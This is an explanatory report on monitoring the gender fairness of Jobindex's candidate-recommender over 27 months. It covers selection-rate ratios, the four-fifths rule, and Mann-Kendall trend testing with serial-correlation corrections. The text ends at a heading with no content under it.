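# Monitoring the fairness of a deployed hiring recommender over time: telling a change in the model from a change in the candidate pool

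## Hiring recommenders, candidate pools and fairness scores

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) tracked the software that suggests job candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months. By the score it used, the software became slightly fairer to women, although nobody retrained the model in that time.

### What a candidate recommender does

Software of this kind is a candidate recommender, which scores the CVs in a database against a job and returns the best-scoring candidates. The survey *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (Kumar, Grosz, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from a job recommender, which starts from a job seeker and returns vacancies. Job seekers can see the vacancies a job recommender returns, but a candidate recommender shows its results to a recruiter, so the people it passes over have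 no way of noticing.

Jobindex's model is a cross-encoder, a type of language model that reads two texts together, in this case a job posting and a CV. It outputs one number, the matching score. The company trained it on replies from people whom recruiters had contacted about jobs, some interested and some not. The system sorts CVs by score and shows a recruiter the top 100, a list called the slate. Kaya and Bogers chose 100 after checking how many candidates recruiters had looked at per job in a sample of 33,569 earlier jobs. The recruiter can work through the slate and then search the database by hand, or skip the slate. Either way, the recruiter decides whom to contact, usually 15 to 25 people.

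The candidate pool is the set of CVs that the system can recommend at a given time. It changes as people register, rewrite their CVs after a course or a redundancy, take them offline once they find work, put them back, and eventually leave. The Jobindex database has also grown. Kaya and Bogers reported over 160,000 CVs in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) and over 180,000 in their 2026 paper. These totals hide much of the movement, because the count stays the same when an electrician leaves and a nurse joins. The pool's composition, meaning who is in it and what their CVs say, therefore matters more for a fairness score than its size does.

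A cross-encoder scores each CV separately, so a person's score does not depend on who else is in the database, but their place on the slate does. Someone who ranks 95th for a job in March will miss the slate for an identical job in April if ten people with closer-matching CVs register in between, even though neither the model nor that person's CV has changed.

### Selection rates and their ratio

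Most fairness scores for such a system start from counts. A group's selection rate is the share of its members in the pool who make it through some step: the system recommends them, or a recruiter views them, or a recruiter contacts them. The selection-rate ratio divides women's rate by men's:

selection-rate ratio = (women selected ÷ women in the pool) ÷ (men selected ÷ men in the pool)

If a pool has 400 CVs from women and 600 from men, and a slate has 34 women and 66 men, then women's selection rate is 34/400, or 8.5%, and men's is 66/600, or 11%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a ratio of about 0.77. A ratio of 1 is parity. A ratio below 1 means women are underrepresented on the slate relative to their share of the pool, and a ratio above 1 means men are. For a monthly figure, Kaya and Bogers combine all the month's slates before dividing, so a person who appears on five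 slates counts five times.

The ratio is the same whether the 34 women fill the top of the slate or the bottom, although recruiters do not read both ends with equal care. One recruiter interviewed for Kaya and Bogers's 2025 paper said that distraction would set in at around the twentieth CV. Some measures account for rank, but the ratio is easier to compute and explain.

The ratio is based on demographic parity, which requires that a person's chance of selection not depend on gender or whichever other attribute is being examined. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a young man and an old woman, who must have the same probability of appearing on the list for a job. Demographic parity does not take into account whether either person can do the job. Kumar and colleagues found that it is the most widely used definition of fairness in research on recruitment recommenders, partly because it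 is easy to adapt from simpler yes-or-no decisions.

Conditional demographic parity uses that missing information by requiring equal selection rates only among people in the same stratum, such as those qualified for the job. When the stratum is qualified candidates, this is very close to what Kumar and colleagues list as equal opportunity. The Jobindex researchers arrived at the conditional version by interviewing 40 job seekers, recruiters, other Jobindex staff and company representatives. Most of them put qualifications first, and many then wanted the shortlist to reflect the makeup of the qualified people available. One interviewee reasoned that if five of 25 qualified candidates are women, then one in five of the people contacted should be a woman.

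Conditioning on qualification can make a gap disappear from the fairness score. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people in the example qualify for the job, 68 women and 132 men, and that the slate draws only on them. The same slate that scored 0.77 then includes half of the qualified women (34 of 68) and half of the qualified men (66 of 132), so its conditional ratio is exactly 1. The gap is now in who counts as qualified, since 17% of the women and 22% of the men meet the definition, which is again a ratio of 0.77.

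Whether 1 or 0.77 is the better description depends on why fewer women qualify. Kaya and Bogers point out that in a society that men have long dominated, women's work experience and education may differ from men's for unfair reasons, and a measure that conditions on qualifications then includes the effects of that unfairness. They also leave open who decides what counts as qualified.

The monthly score in the Jobindex series has a slightly misleading name. Kaya and Bogers call it the CDP ratio, after conditional demographic parity, but the stratum they use is every CV that was available and online that month. By their own definitions, a conditional ratio whose stratum is the entire database is demographic parity. The monthly score is therefore very close to unconditional demographic parity and does not account for who could do which job. In a separate analysis in the same paper, they compare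 candidates within job categories, and they leave finer comparisons, based on structured qualifications, to future work.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual threshold for these ratios is the four-fifths rule in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978 and are part of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations (EEOC, 2024). Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it to. The slate in the example, at 0.77, would fall below this threshold.

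The threshold has exceptions in both directions. A gap smaller than one-fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and practically, or if the employer has discouraged people in the group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made the pool of women or minority candidates "atypical" of the group's normal applicants. This last exception covers cases where the ratio is low because of who is in the pool.

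Programmers have since built the rule into algorithmic fairness toolkits as a metric. Watkins and Chen (2024) traced this spread and described how the metric conflicts with the legal terms it borrows from. Under the guidelines, a low ratio opens an inquiry, in which an employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is valid for the job. A program that treats 0.80 as a pass mark leaves out this inquiry.

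The 0.8 threshold has even less support outside the United States. Kaya and Bogers note that it reflects US practice and may not apply in the EU, and they use it in their charts only as an illustration. They shade the band from 0.8 to 1.2, which is 20% on either side of parity. But the US rule compares every group with the one that has the highest rate, so if women had the higher rate, it would flag a disparity only once the women-to-men ratio passed 1.25.

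The rule's standing has also weakened in the United States, though 0.80 is still a convenient line to draw on a chart. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, and the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to them from the federal government's hiring regulations. The guidelines remained in the federal code after that opinion, according to Mondaq. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of the guidelines' interpretive parts for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but that no final rule had yet appeared.

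### One audit or a series

A one-time audit computes the ratio for a single period. A longitudinal audit repeats the calculation at regular intervals, with the same definitions, to produce a series. From a single ratio of 0.77, an auditor can conclude that the slate underrepresents women, but can't tell whether the ratio has risen from 0.70 a year earlier or fallen from 0.84.

The US guidelines allow evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable. Pooling months makes the estimate more stable but averages out any changes within the period. An auditor who wants to see those changes has to analyze each month separately and accept noisier estimates. Jobindex has a practical reason to do this, since Kaya and Bogers plan a framework for periodic audits, which they understand the EU AI Act to require for hiring systems.

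Once there is a series, someone has to explain its movements. Several things could be behind a rise or a fall:

- The model may have changed, so that the same CV now gets a different score for the same job.
- The pool may have changed. If 50 women who were not on the example slate take their CVs offline, women's selection rate becomes 34/350 and the ratio goes from 0.77 to 0.88. That clears the four-fifths line with the same 100 people on the slate. (If none of the 50 was qualified for the job, the conditional ratio stays at 1.)
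- The jobs may have changed. A month with many nursing vacancies draws on different people from a month with many vacancies for electricians.
- The people using the system may have changed their habits, which matters most when the score counts views or contacts.
- The measurement may have changed, for instance the method by which auditors infer the gender of people who have not stated it.

The right response depends on which of these changes raised the ratio. If the model changed, engineers need to find out what they altered and decide whether to reverse it. If 50 women found jobs and left, the ratio did rise, but the women who remain are no better off. If only the gender labels changed, no candidate was affected.

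Kaya and Bogers suggest several of these causes in one paper. They suggest that the recommender's own score may have risen because the gender makeup of the CV database shifted. The score also rose for the choices of recruiters who consulted the slate, and they propose that these recruiters had gradually learned its strengths and weaknesses. They attribute the month-to-month swings to workload, since recruiters are told to spend less time per job in busy periods. They tested one cause directly by repeating the analysis with only the CVs whose owners had stated their gender, and the trends held. The other explanations are plausible and cautiously offered, but they are guesses that fit the pattern, and other causes could fit it too.

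### Two meanings of "model drift"

People often describe a moving score as "model drift", but the term has two meanings, so a manager who hears it cannot tell what changed. It can mean that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have changed because the company retrained the model or installed a new version. It can also mean that the weights have stayed the same but the model performs differently because its inputs have changed. If nobody retrained the Jobindex model, it did not drift in the first sense, but it may well have drifted in the second, with the same weights performing differently on new CVs.

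A frozen model is one whose learned weights have not changed since deployment. Model change is a change in the score the system gives to the same CV for the same job. Fairness drift is a change in a deployed system's fairness score over time, whether the cause is the model or something else.

A model can change in this sense even if its weights stay the same. For example, if engineers alter how the system shortens long CVs before the model reads them, the same CV may get a different score. So even if nobody has retrained a recommender, changes to the surrounding software could still have changed its scores.

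## The Jobindex study: 27 months of a recommender that was never retrained

Kaya and Bogers set out to compare the fairness of candidate lists produced in three ways at Jobindex: by recruiters searching by hand, by the recommender alone, and by recruiters who look at the recommender's slate first. They calculated a ratio for every month, but they write that the overall differences interested them more than the month-to-month variation. Their 2026 paper covers the rise in the recommender's own score in one short paragraph.

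The paper was published at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability, according to an announcement by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. It is part of FairMatch, a three-year project between the university and Jobindex. Innovation Fund Denmark supports the project with 1 million kroner, and Jobindex is involved in about 15% of recruitments in Denmark, according to the company's *FairMatch project for fair recruiting*. When the project was starting in 2024, the plans included a "fairness dashboard" for Jobindex to track its own metrics, according to the IT University of Copenhagen's *AI driven job matching has a bias problem*, so monthly series like the ones in this study may become routine there. Outside researchers cannot easily rerun the analysis because only one author, Kaya, who works for both Jobindex and the university, had access to the data.

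### Skipped slates and checked slates

The data cover 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters contacted 1,348,916 candidates about these jobs, roughly 23 per job. The database holds a little over 180,000 CVs, so recruiters must often have contacted the same person about more than one job.

The recommender produced a slate of 100 candidates for each of the 58,765 jobs. For 21,695 jobs (37%), recruiters skipped the slate and found everyone by searching the database. For the other 37,070, they checked the slate first and could then search for more people. This gives three scenarios to compare: the slates alone, on all jobs; human recruiting, on the jobs where recruiters skipped the slate; and human plus AI recruiting, on the jobs where they checked it.

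The study is a quasi-experiment because recruiters chose which slates to check. In a randomized experiment, the skipped and checked jobs would have differed only by chance. At Jobindex, they may also have differed systematically. For example, a recruiter who has filled the same kind of post many times may not bother with the slate, and if those posts are mostly in construction, the skipped jobs will include more construction jobs than the checked ones.

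### From slates to a monthly ratio

For each job, Kaya and Bogers recorded up to five sets of candidates:

- the full slate of 100;
- the top K of the slate, where K is the number of people whom recruiters actually contacted about that job;
- the candidates whose entry in a list a recruiter saw;
- the candidates whose CV a recruiter clicked on;
- the candidates whom a recruiter contacted.

The top K is a hypothetical list of the people who would have heard from Jobindex about a job if the recommender had sent the messages itself. If a recruiter contacted 18 people, the top K is the recommender's first 18. Having the same number of people on both lists makes them easier to compare.

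For each month, Kaya and Bogers combined the sets from all the jobs that recruiters completed, counting candidates each time they appeared. They then calculated the selection-rate ratio from the places women and men held in the combined sets, using the CVs online that month as the candidate pool.

For people who had not stated their gender, they inferred it from first names.

The full-slate series counts places on slates rather than people. Recruiters completed about 2,200 jobs in an average month, which makes some 220,000 places, more than there are CVs in the database. A group's selection rate in this series is therefore the average number of places per member rather than the share of members selected, and it can exceed 1. Dividing the women's rate by the men's still works, but someone whose CV suits many jobs influences the result much more than someone whose CV suits one.

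The monthly ratio amounts to plain demographic parity, despite its name, because it uses every CV online as the comparison pool. It compares the slate for an electrician's job with a pool that also includes nurses and receptionists, so it depends on which jobs came in that month as well as on who was in the pool.

Because every slate has the same length, some contain many people who do not fit the job very well. One Jobindex employee told Kaya and Bogers about a specialist software job for which the database held nine suitable people. A slate for that job would still have 100 names, at least 91 of them unsuitable. This problem affects the top K less, though K would usually be more than nine too.

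### The average ratios

Women were underrepresented on average in all of these sets. The table shows the mean ratio and trend test result for each of the main series.

| Series | Jobs | Mean ratio | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full slate | All 58,765 | 0.642 | Rising, not significant |
| Top K of the slate | All 58,765 | 0.699 | Rising, p = .022 |
| Contacted, human recruiting | 21,695 skipped | 0.813 | Rising, p = .28 |
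| Full slate | 37,070 checked | 0.659 | Rising, p < .05 |
| Top K of the slate | 37,070 checked | 0.710 | Rising, p < .05 |
| Viewed, human plus AI | 37,070 checked | 0.734 | Rising, p < .05 |
| Clicked, human plus AI | 37,070 checked | 0.783 | Rising, p < .05 |
| Contacted, human plus AI | 37,070 checked | 0.854 | Rising, p < .05 |

The ratio for the recommender's top K averaged 0.114 lower than the ratio for candidates whom recruiters found and contacted on their own. Kaya and Bogers checked this difference with a permutation test. If the two methods were equally fair, chance alone would determine which had the higher ratio in any given month. They therefore swapped the two labels at random, month by month, and repeated this 100,000 times. The average difference was as large as the real one in fewer than one in a thousand repetitions.

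According to the Jobindex study, the recommender may have learned to favor men from old data. Until September 2021, recruiters at Jobindex saw candidates' names and photos in the search results, and the model may have picked up the recruiters' habits from that period. This could explain why the recommender's ratio is low, but not why it rose, since the model was not retrained during the study.

On the checked jobs, the ratio rises at every step from the full slate to the people contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to recruiters thinking harder about whom to contact than about whose CV to open. They conclude that the combination of recruiters and recommender is "more than the sum of its parts" and produces the fairest lists.

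It would be a stretch to read that comparison as a clean measure of what the slates contribute.

The slates averaged 0.642 over all jobs and 0.659 on the checked jobs, so the skipped slates must have averaged roughly 0.61. Recruiters had no influence on the content of either group of slates, so the recommender evidently already listed relatively more women for the checked jobs, by about 0.05. That difference is as large as the gap between the people contacted on checked jobs (0.854) and on skipped jobs (0.813), so recruiters' choice of which slates to check could explain some or even all of that gap.

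Kaya and Bogers give this gap as 0.063, but 0.854 minus 0.813 is 0.041. The larger figure fits a comparison that includes only the people recruiters found by searching after they had checked the slate. Those people had a mean ratio of 0.876, which is 0.063 above human recruiting. The people recruiters contacted straight from the slate had a ratio of 0.791, slightly below human recruiting but well above the recommender's own top K.

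### The trends

Kaya and Bogers looked for trends with a modified Mann-Kendall test, which checks whether a series tends to rise or fall and accounts for similarity between neighboring months. They measured the size of each trend with Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of months.

For the recommender's top K on all jobs, the slope was 0.0021 a month, with a Kendall's tau of 0.32 and a p-value of .022. A tau of 0.32 means the later month had the higher ratio in about two-thirds of the pairs of months. The full slate also drifted upward, but not significantly.

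A slope of 0.0021 a month adds up to about 0.055 from the first month to the last. A straight line with that slope through the mean of 0.699 would rise from about 0.67 to about 0.73, still far below the four-fifths line at 0.80. At the same pace, the ratio would take almost three more years to reach 0.80, and nothing in the data guarantees that it would keep rising. In the earlier example's pool of 400 women for every 600 men, the change would raise the number of women in a top 23 from about 7.1 to about 7.5, or two more women for every five jobs.

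The rise is also modest compared with how much the monthly values usually vary. Kaya and Bogers give the top-K mean as 0.699 ± 0.007. If the ± 0.007 is a standard error, as it is in their results for job categories, a typical month differed from the mean by about 0.036, and the whole 27-month rise is about one and a half times that.

Recruiters determine K, which complicates using the top-K series as a score for the recommender alone. If they began to contact fewer people per job, the series could move even with the same model and the same pool. Women do better near the top of the slates than further down, so a smaller K would tend to raise the ratio. The effect is probably small, since going from 100 candidates to about 23 raises the mean by only 0.057, and recruiters normally stay between 15 and 25. But Kaya and Bogers do not report whether K changed over the period.

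In human recruiting, the ratio for contacted candidates had a steeper slope, 0.0033 a month, but a lower tau of 0.20 and a p-value of .28, so the trend was not significant. The ratio came close to parity in the last two months. Kaya and Bogers rule out training as the explanation, because recruiters had not received any around that time. The viewed and clicked series in human recruiting also rose slightly, but not significantly.

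All five series for human plus AI recruiting rose significantly (p < .05 for each). Kaya and Bogers do not give the individual slopes, so it is unclear whether fairness rose faster among the people contacted than in the slates.

Every series also fluctuates from month to month around these trends, and Kaya and Bogers tentatively attribute these swings to workload. Recruiters had told them in interviews that they might overlook relevant people when short of time. Time pressure could well explain the swings in the people viewed, clicked and contacted, but not directly those in the full slates, because the system lists 100 people for a job however busy the recruiter is. Busy months may bring different kinds of jobs, though, which would affect the slates.

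### How Kaya and Bogers explain the rise

Nobody retrained the model during the 27 months, so the Jobindex study suggests that the rise seen in the recommender's top K "could be due to a change" in the gender balance of the CV database. The study does not test this explanation.

The paper does not report the pool's composition for each month, so readers cannot check whether the gender makeup changed, or in which direction. Kaya and Bogers must have had the numbers, since calculating the monthly ratio requires counting the women and men online. Publishing those two counts for each month would show whether the makeup changed, but not whether the change caused the rise, because the ratio already divides by the size of each group.

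Ruling out retraining also doesn't leave the candidate pool as the only explanation. The same model can recommend a different mix of candidates if recruiters bring it different jobs, and the paper gives no monthly figures on the mix of jobs either.

Kaya and Bogers write that the "only possible explanation" they can offer for the increase in human plus AI recruiting is that recruiters needed time to learn the strengths and weaknesses of the slates, and could then balance their selections better. In their conclusions, they again say only that the increase is "possibly" a learning effect.

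Their article on how recruiters took up the recommender, based on 17 months of data and 41,390 jobs, fits this account. According to the summary by NERDS, habit and a lack of trust in AI held back adoption at first. This is evidence that recruiters became more willing to use the slates, but not that they became better at choosing a balanced list from them. Recruiters' skill also can't explain the rise in two of the five series, the slates and their top K, because both are exactly as the system produced them.

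### Job categories, recruiters and replies

Kaya and Bogers also calculated ratios within 87 job categories, comparing the people contacted in a category with the CVs that a classifier had placed in it. These ratios are conditional on job category, so electricians are compared with other electricians. Women were overrepresented among the people contacted in 13 categories (15%), and the ratio favored men in the other 85%.

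Recruiters did not always contact an occupation's majority gender at a higher rate. Women had 63.7% of the CVs in childcare, but the ratio there was 0.73, so recruiters contacted men at a higher rate. Among electricians, 81.3% of whom were men, the ratio was 0.59. Executive management was the only one of the ten most male-dominated categories in which women had the higher rate, with a ratio of 1.39. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be compensating for the gender skew they see in an occupation. That could explain childcare and executive management, but not the other nine male-dominated categories, where compensating would have meant contacting women at a higher rate.

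The category figures are averages over the whole period and cover only the people contacted. They therefore show how much the ratio varies between kinds of jobs, but not whether the recommender's ratio rose within any one kind.

In a statistical model that grouped jobs by recruiter, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in fairness. Staff turnover is therefore unlikely to have moved the monthly scores much, although a change in habits that all recruiters shared would not show up in this figure. Kaya and Bogers also compared each job's ratio with the share of contacted candidates who replied positively. The correlation was 0.067, which is statistically significant with more than 57,000 jobs but negligible in size. Lists with a higher ratio did not get a lower share of positive replies, so the study gives no sign that recruiters gave up interested candidates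 to reach more women.

### Limits that the authors state

Kaya and Bogers acknowledge that they found only a correlation between looking at a slate and a recruiter's later searches, and cannot say how one affects the other. They also note that the ratios within a category might differ between the slates and the people contacted.

Their data allow for only two genders, and inferring gender from first names may be less accurate for people from some cultural backgrounds. Jobindex does not record cultural background, so they could not check this. They have not yet examined age or ethnicity. They caution that the findings come from one company in one country and may not hold for other recruiters or labor markets.

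## Testing whether a fairness score is rising or falling

A selection-rate ratio changes a little every month, so nearly every series ends higher or lower than it began. A trend test checks whether the movement is more than chance would produce. Kaya and Bogers used a version of the Mann-Kendall test, a standard tool in hydrology and climate research. Most of the evidence about its reliability comes from those fields, but the arithmetic is the same for fairness scores.

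### Comparing every pair of months

Suppose a recommender's monthly ratios over six months are 0.66, 0.70, 0.68, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.74. These six values form 15 pairs. The change per month for each pair is the later value minus the earlier one, divided by the number of months between them. The table lists the results.

| | To month 2 | To month 3 | To month 4 | To month 5 | To month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
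| From month 1 (0.66) | +0.040 | +0.010 | +0.017 | +0.008 | +0.016 |
| From month 2 (0.70) | | −0.020 | +0.005 | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| From month 3 (0.68) | | | +0.030 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| From month 4 (0.71) | | | | −0.020 | +0.015 |
| From month 5 (0.69) | | | | | +0.050 |

The Mann-Kendall test uses only the sign of the difference between the values in each pair. Twelve pairs rise and three fall, so the test statistic, S, is 12 − 3 = 9. A pair of equal values would add 0. Kendall's tau is S divided by the number of pairs, here 9/15, or 0.6.

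If the ratio were unrelated to time, all 720 possible orders of these six values would be equally likely, and S would average zero. S is 9 or more in 49 of the orders and −9 or less in another 49, so the p-value, the probability of an S at least this far from zero by chance alone, is 98/720, or .136. The ratio rose by 0.08 from the first month to the last, but the trend is not significant at the usual 5% level. With only six months of data, a rising trend is significant at that level only if the ratio falls in at most one of the 15 pairs of months.

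Counting orders soon becomes laborious. PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recommends a table of exact probabilities for up to ten observations and a normal approximation for more. The approximation needs the variance of S:

Var(S) = n(n − 1)(2n + 5) / 18

Here n is the number of months. The next step is to convert S into a standard score:

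Z = (S − 1) / √Var(S) if S is positive, and (S + 1) / √Var(S) if S is negative

The 1 is a continuity correction, which adjusts for S moving in jumps while the normal curve is smooth. A Z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For the six months, Var(S) is 28.3 and Z is 8/5.32, or 1.50, which gives a p-value of .133, close to the exact figure. Tied values lower the variance slightly, and the full formula has a term for them. An auditor can mostly avoid ties by running the test on unrounded ratios.

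S measures how consistently the ratio rises but not how fast. Sen's slope, which is usually reported with S, estimates the speed. Here it is the median of the 15 numbers in the table, which gives an estimated rise of 0.010 a month.

### Why ranks and medians suit this ratio

If a data error changed the final month's ratio from 0.74 to 0.94, the same twelve pairs would rise, so S would still be 9. Sen's slope would increase from 0.010 to 0.017. The ordinary least-squares slope would increase from 0.011 to 0.040, because a point far from the others strongly affects a least-squares fit.

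A selection-rate ratio can't fall below 0 but can go well above 1, even though ratios of 0.5 and 2 describe equally large disparities in opposite directions. Some analysts therefore prefer its logarithm. This choice doesn't affect the Mann-Kendall test, because taking logarithms leaves the order of the months unchanged. Dividing men's rate by women's instead would only reverse the sign of S. Sen's slope does depend on the scale, so analysts should state whether they used the ratio or its logarithm.

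The Mann-Kendall test does not require normally distributed data and handles missing values well, according to *Re-evaluation of the Power of the Mann-Kendall Test for Detecting Monotonic Trends* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2020). If one month's data are missing, the auditor has fewer pairs of months to compare.

### Steps, reversals and seasons

The test is designed for monotonic trends, which go in one direction throughout but not necessarily in a straight line. An auditor who looks only at tau, the slope and the p-value can misread other patterns.

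A single jump can produce a tau and Sen's slope that look like a steady rise. Suppose a ratio stays at one level for 13 months, jumps by 0.05, and stays at the new level for 14 months, with only tiny fluctuations. Of the 351 pairs of months, 182 span the jump, and the ratio rises in all of them. In the other 169, it rises and falls about equally often. Tau is then about 0.52 and Sen's slope about 0.0022 a month, although the only lasting change was the jump. The published slope for the Jobindex recommender's top K is 0.0021. Its tau is lower, at 0.32, but a jump with larger monthly fluctuations would also give a lower tau, so these two numbers can't distinguish a gradual rise from a sudden one. A change-point test is better for detecting a jump. It looks for the date that best divides the series into two levels, and some versions, such as Pettitt's test, also use ranks.

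A rise followed by a fall can cancel out. The series 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.73, 0.69, 0.65 has six rising pairs and nine falling ones, so S is only −3 and the test detects neither change. *Beyond Mann Kendall* (2026), a technical paper on groundwater monitoring, describes the same problem with pollution that builds up after a leak, levels off and then declines. It recommends penalized splines, which are smooth curves that can change direction. A chart of the monthly values would also show the rise and fall.

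Seasonality is a plausible problem at Jobindex, where recruiters' workload varies through the year. A series that starts in a low season and ends in a high one can appear to have a trend. *Effects of the prewhitening method, the time granularity, and the time segmentation* (Collaud Coen, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) recommends the seasonal version of the test when there is a cycle. The seasonal Kendall test compares each calendar month only with the same month in other years, then adds up the results. This removes the cycle but uses far fewer comparisons. In 27 months, three calendar months occur three times and nine occur twice, which leaves 18 of the 351 possible pairs. At least 14 of the 18 would have to show a rise for an upward trend to be significant at the 5% level.

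### Why neighboring months cause false alarms

The p-value calculation assumes that every order of the months is equally likely. That assumption fails if neighboring months resemble each other (serial correlation, or autocorrelation). A CV database is likely to have this problem, because most of the people online in March are still online in April. Chance alone can then produce a long run of high or low scores that looks like a trend.

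Romano and Tirlea (2024) point out in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* that the null hypothesis of the Mann-Kendall test is stronger than "there is no trend". It says that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. A series with no trend can violate this through serial correlation alone, and they prove that the false alarm rate can then stay above 5% however long the series is.

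If the correlation between neighboring months is 0.3 and fades to 0.09 at two months, 0.027 at three, and so on, the variance of S in a long series is about 1 + 2 × (0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …), or 1.86, times what the formula gives. Z therefore varies about 1.36 times as widely as it should, and it falls outside ±1.96 in about 15% of series that have no trend. Wang and colleagues found the same 15% when they simulated series of 50 and 100 observations. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of Z was 13.2 instead of 1.

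### The Hamed-Rao correction

Kaya and Bogers used the correction that Hamed and Rao published in 1998. It leaves S, tau and Sen's slope alone and replaces the variance with a more realistic one. The code of *Modified Mann-Kendall Test For Serially Correlated Data*, a function for the statistical language R, carries it out in five steps:

1. Calculate Sen's slope and subtract the estimated trend from every month.
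2. Rank the values that remain, and calculate the autocorrelation of the ranks at each lag. Lag 1 compares months that are one apart, lag 2 months that are two apart, and so on.
3. Keep the autocorrelations that are statistically significant, meaning larger than 1.96/√n in either direction, and set the others to zero.
4. Combine those that are left into a correction factor.
5. Multiply Var(S) by the factor and recalculate Z.

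With r(k) for the autocorrelation at lag k, the factor is:

factor = 1 + [2 / (n(n − 1)(n − 2))] × the sum over all lags k of (n − k)(n − k − 1)(n − k − 2) × r(k)

Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent months that would carry as much information. Removing the trend first matters because a real trend also makes neighboring months alike. If the score is rising, for example, the low months cluster at the start and the high months at the end. Without removing the trend, the correction would count part of it as serial correlation.

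The third step works poorly when the series is short. With 27 months, the cutoff is 1.96/√27, or 0.38, so the correction ignores an estimated autocorrelation of 0.3 and leaves the variance unchanged, even though a true autocorrelation of that size roughly triples the false alarms. Significant negative autocorrelations can also push the factor below 1, which makes the corrected p-value smaller than the original.

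Yue, Pilon and colleagues (2002), in *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend*, tested the correction on simulated series with no trend, using 1,000 series for each combination of length and correlation. The correction reduced false alarms in most cases, but with 20 or 50 observations the false alarm rate was still far above 5%. It worked well with 150 observations, which would take more than 12 years to collect for a monthly fairness score.

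### Other corrections

Prewhitening adjusts the data instead of the variance. The analyst estimates the correlation between neighboring months, r, and subtracts r times the previous month's value from each month's value. Kulkarni and von Storch proposed this method in *Monte Carlo experiments on the effect of serial correlation* (1995) after finding that even moderate correlation produced too many false trends. In the simulations by Yue and colleagues, prewhitening brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%.

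However, it also removes part of any real trend. If r is 0.4, a slope of 0.010 a month becomes 0.010 × (1 − r) = 0.006, while the noise shrinks by only about 8%, so the trend is harder to detect. A real trend also inflates the estimate of r, so even more of the trend is removed.

Ordinary prewhitening makes real trends harder to detect, so Yue and colleagues proposed trend-free prewhitening. The analyst subtracts the trend, prewhitens what is left, adds the trend back, and runs the Mann-Kendall test on the result. This recovers much of the lost ability to detect real trends but produces more false positives. Collaud Coen and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. If the lag-1 autocorrelation is significant, they accept a trend only when it is significant with both, and they estimate the slope with a third variant of prewhitening.

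The Yue-Wang correction of 2004 adjusts the variance, as Hamed-Rao does, but uses the autocorrelations of the values themselves instead of their ranks. It usually multiplies the variance by 1 + 2 × the sum of (1 − k/n) × r(k), where r(k) is the autocorrelation at lag k and n is the number of values in the series. Both corrections require choosing how many lags to include. In a 27-month series, the autocorrelation at lag 20 is estimated from only seven pairs of months and is mostly noise. The R Project's *Package {modifiedmk}* includes a version of Yue-Wang that uses only the first lag and one of Hamed-Rao that uses only the first three.

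The same package offers a block bootstrap. The analyst cuts the series into blocks of several consecutive months, draws blocks at random to build many artificial series, and calculates S for each. Neighboring months within a block stay together, so the artificial series keep much of the serial correlation, but the shuffling breaks up any long-term trend. The real S is significant if few of the artificial series have an S as extreme. This method doesn't need a formula for the variance, but a 27-month series has only about seven four-month blocks to shuffle.

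Romano and Tirlea also shuffle the data, but one month at a time. They divide the Mann-Kendall statistic by a standard deviation that allows for autocorrelation, both for the original series and for every shuffled one. If the observations are independent, the false alarm rate equals the chosen level for a series of any length. For most dependent series, it approaches that level only as the series grows, which gives little assurance with 27 months of data.

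Averaging months into quarters is another common remedy, but Collaud Coen and colleagues warn that it may not remove the correlation. It also leaves fewer data points, so with nine quarters instead of 27 months, tau has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level.

### What short series can detect

Fisheries scientists face a similar problem to fairness auditors, since they often have to report trends from 30 or fewer data points. *A simulation study of trend detection methods for integrated ecosystem assessment* (Hardison, Perretti and colleagues, 2019) compared three methods on simulated series of 10, 20 and 30 points with various trends and levels of autocorrelation. The methods were Mann-Kendall, trend-free prewhitening and a generalized least squares method, which fits straight lines with and without autocorrelated errors and keeps the better model. The table gives the results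 for 30 points, averaged over series with no, medium (0.43) and strong (0.9) autocorrelation.

| Method | False alarms when there was no trend | Real trends missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mann-Kendall | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Trend-free prewhitening | 18.1% | 40.5% |
| Generalized least squares | 14.9% | 40.2% |

The averages depend on how much strong autocorrelation the simulations included, and a fairness series may have less. The methods with fewer false alarms missed more real trends. When autocorrelation was strong, neither adjusted method got its false alarm rate down to 5%, even with 650 points. With 10 points, no method detected more than half of the strong trends, even without autocorrelation.

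In short series, the slopes estimated for significant trends also tended to be too steep. When both trend and autocorrelation were strong, the median significant slope was 79% too high in series of 10 points and 21% too high in series of 30. A slope has to be large to be significant in a short series, so overestimates are more likely to reach significance.

The test is more likely to detect a trend when the slope is large relative to the noise. According to Wang and colleagues, with 50 independent observations the slope must be about 0.036 standard deviations per observation for the test to detect it 95% of the time. Scaling that to 27 observations gives a required slope of about 0.09.

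If the ± figures in the Jobindex study are standard errors, the recommender's top-K ratio varied around its trend with a standard deviation of about 0.033, and the ratio for the people recruiters contacted without the slate varied by about 0.085. For a 95% chance of detection, the first ratio would have to rise by about 0.08 over the whole period and the second by about 0.20. Serial correlation would increase both of these minimum rises. Finding no trend in the recruiters' series is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

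### Checking the Jobindex figures

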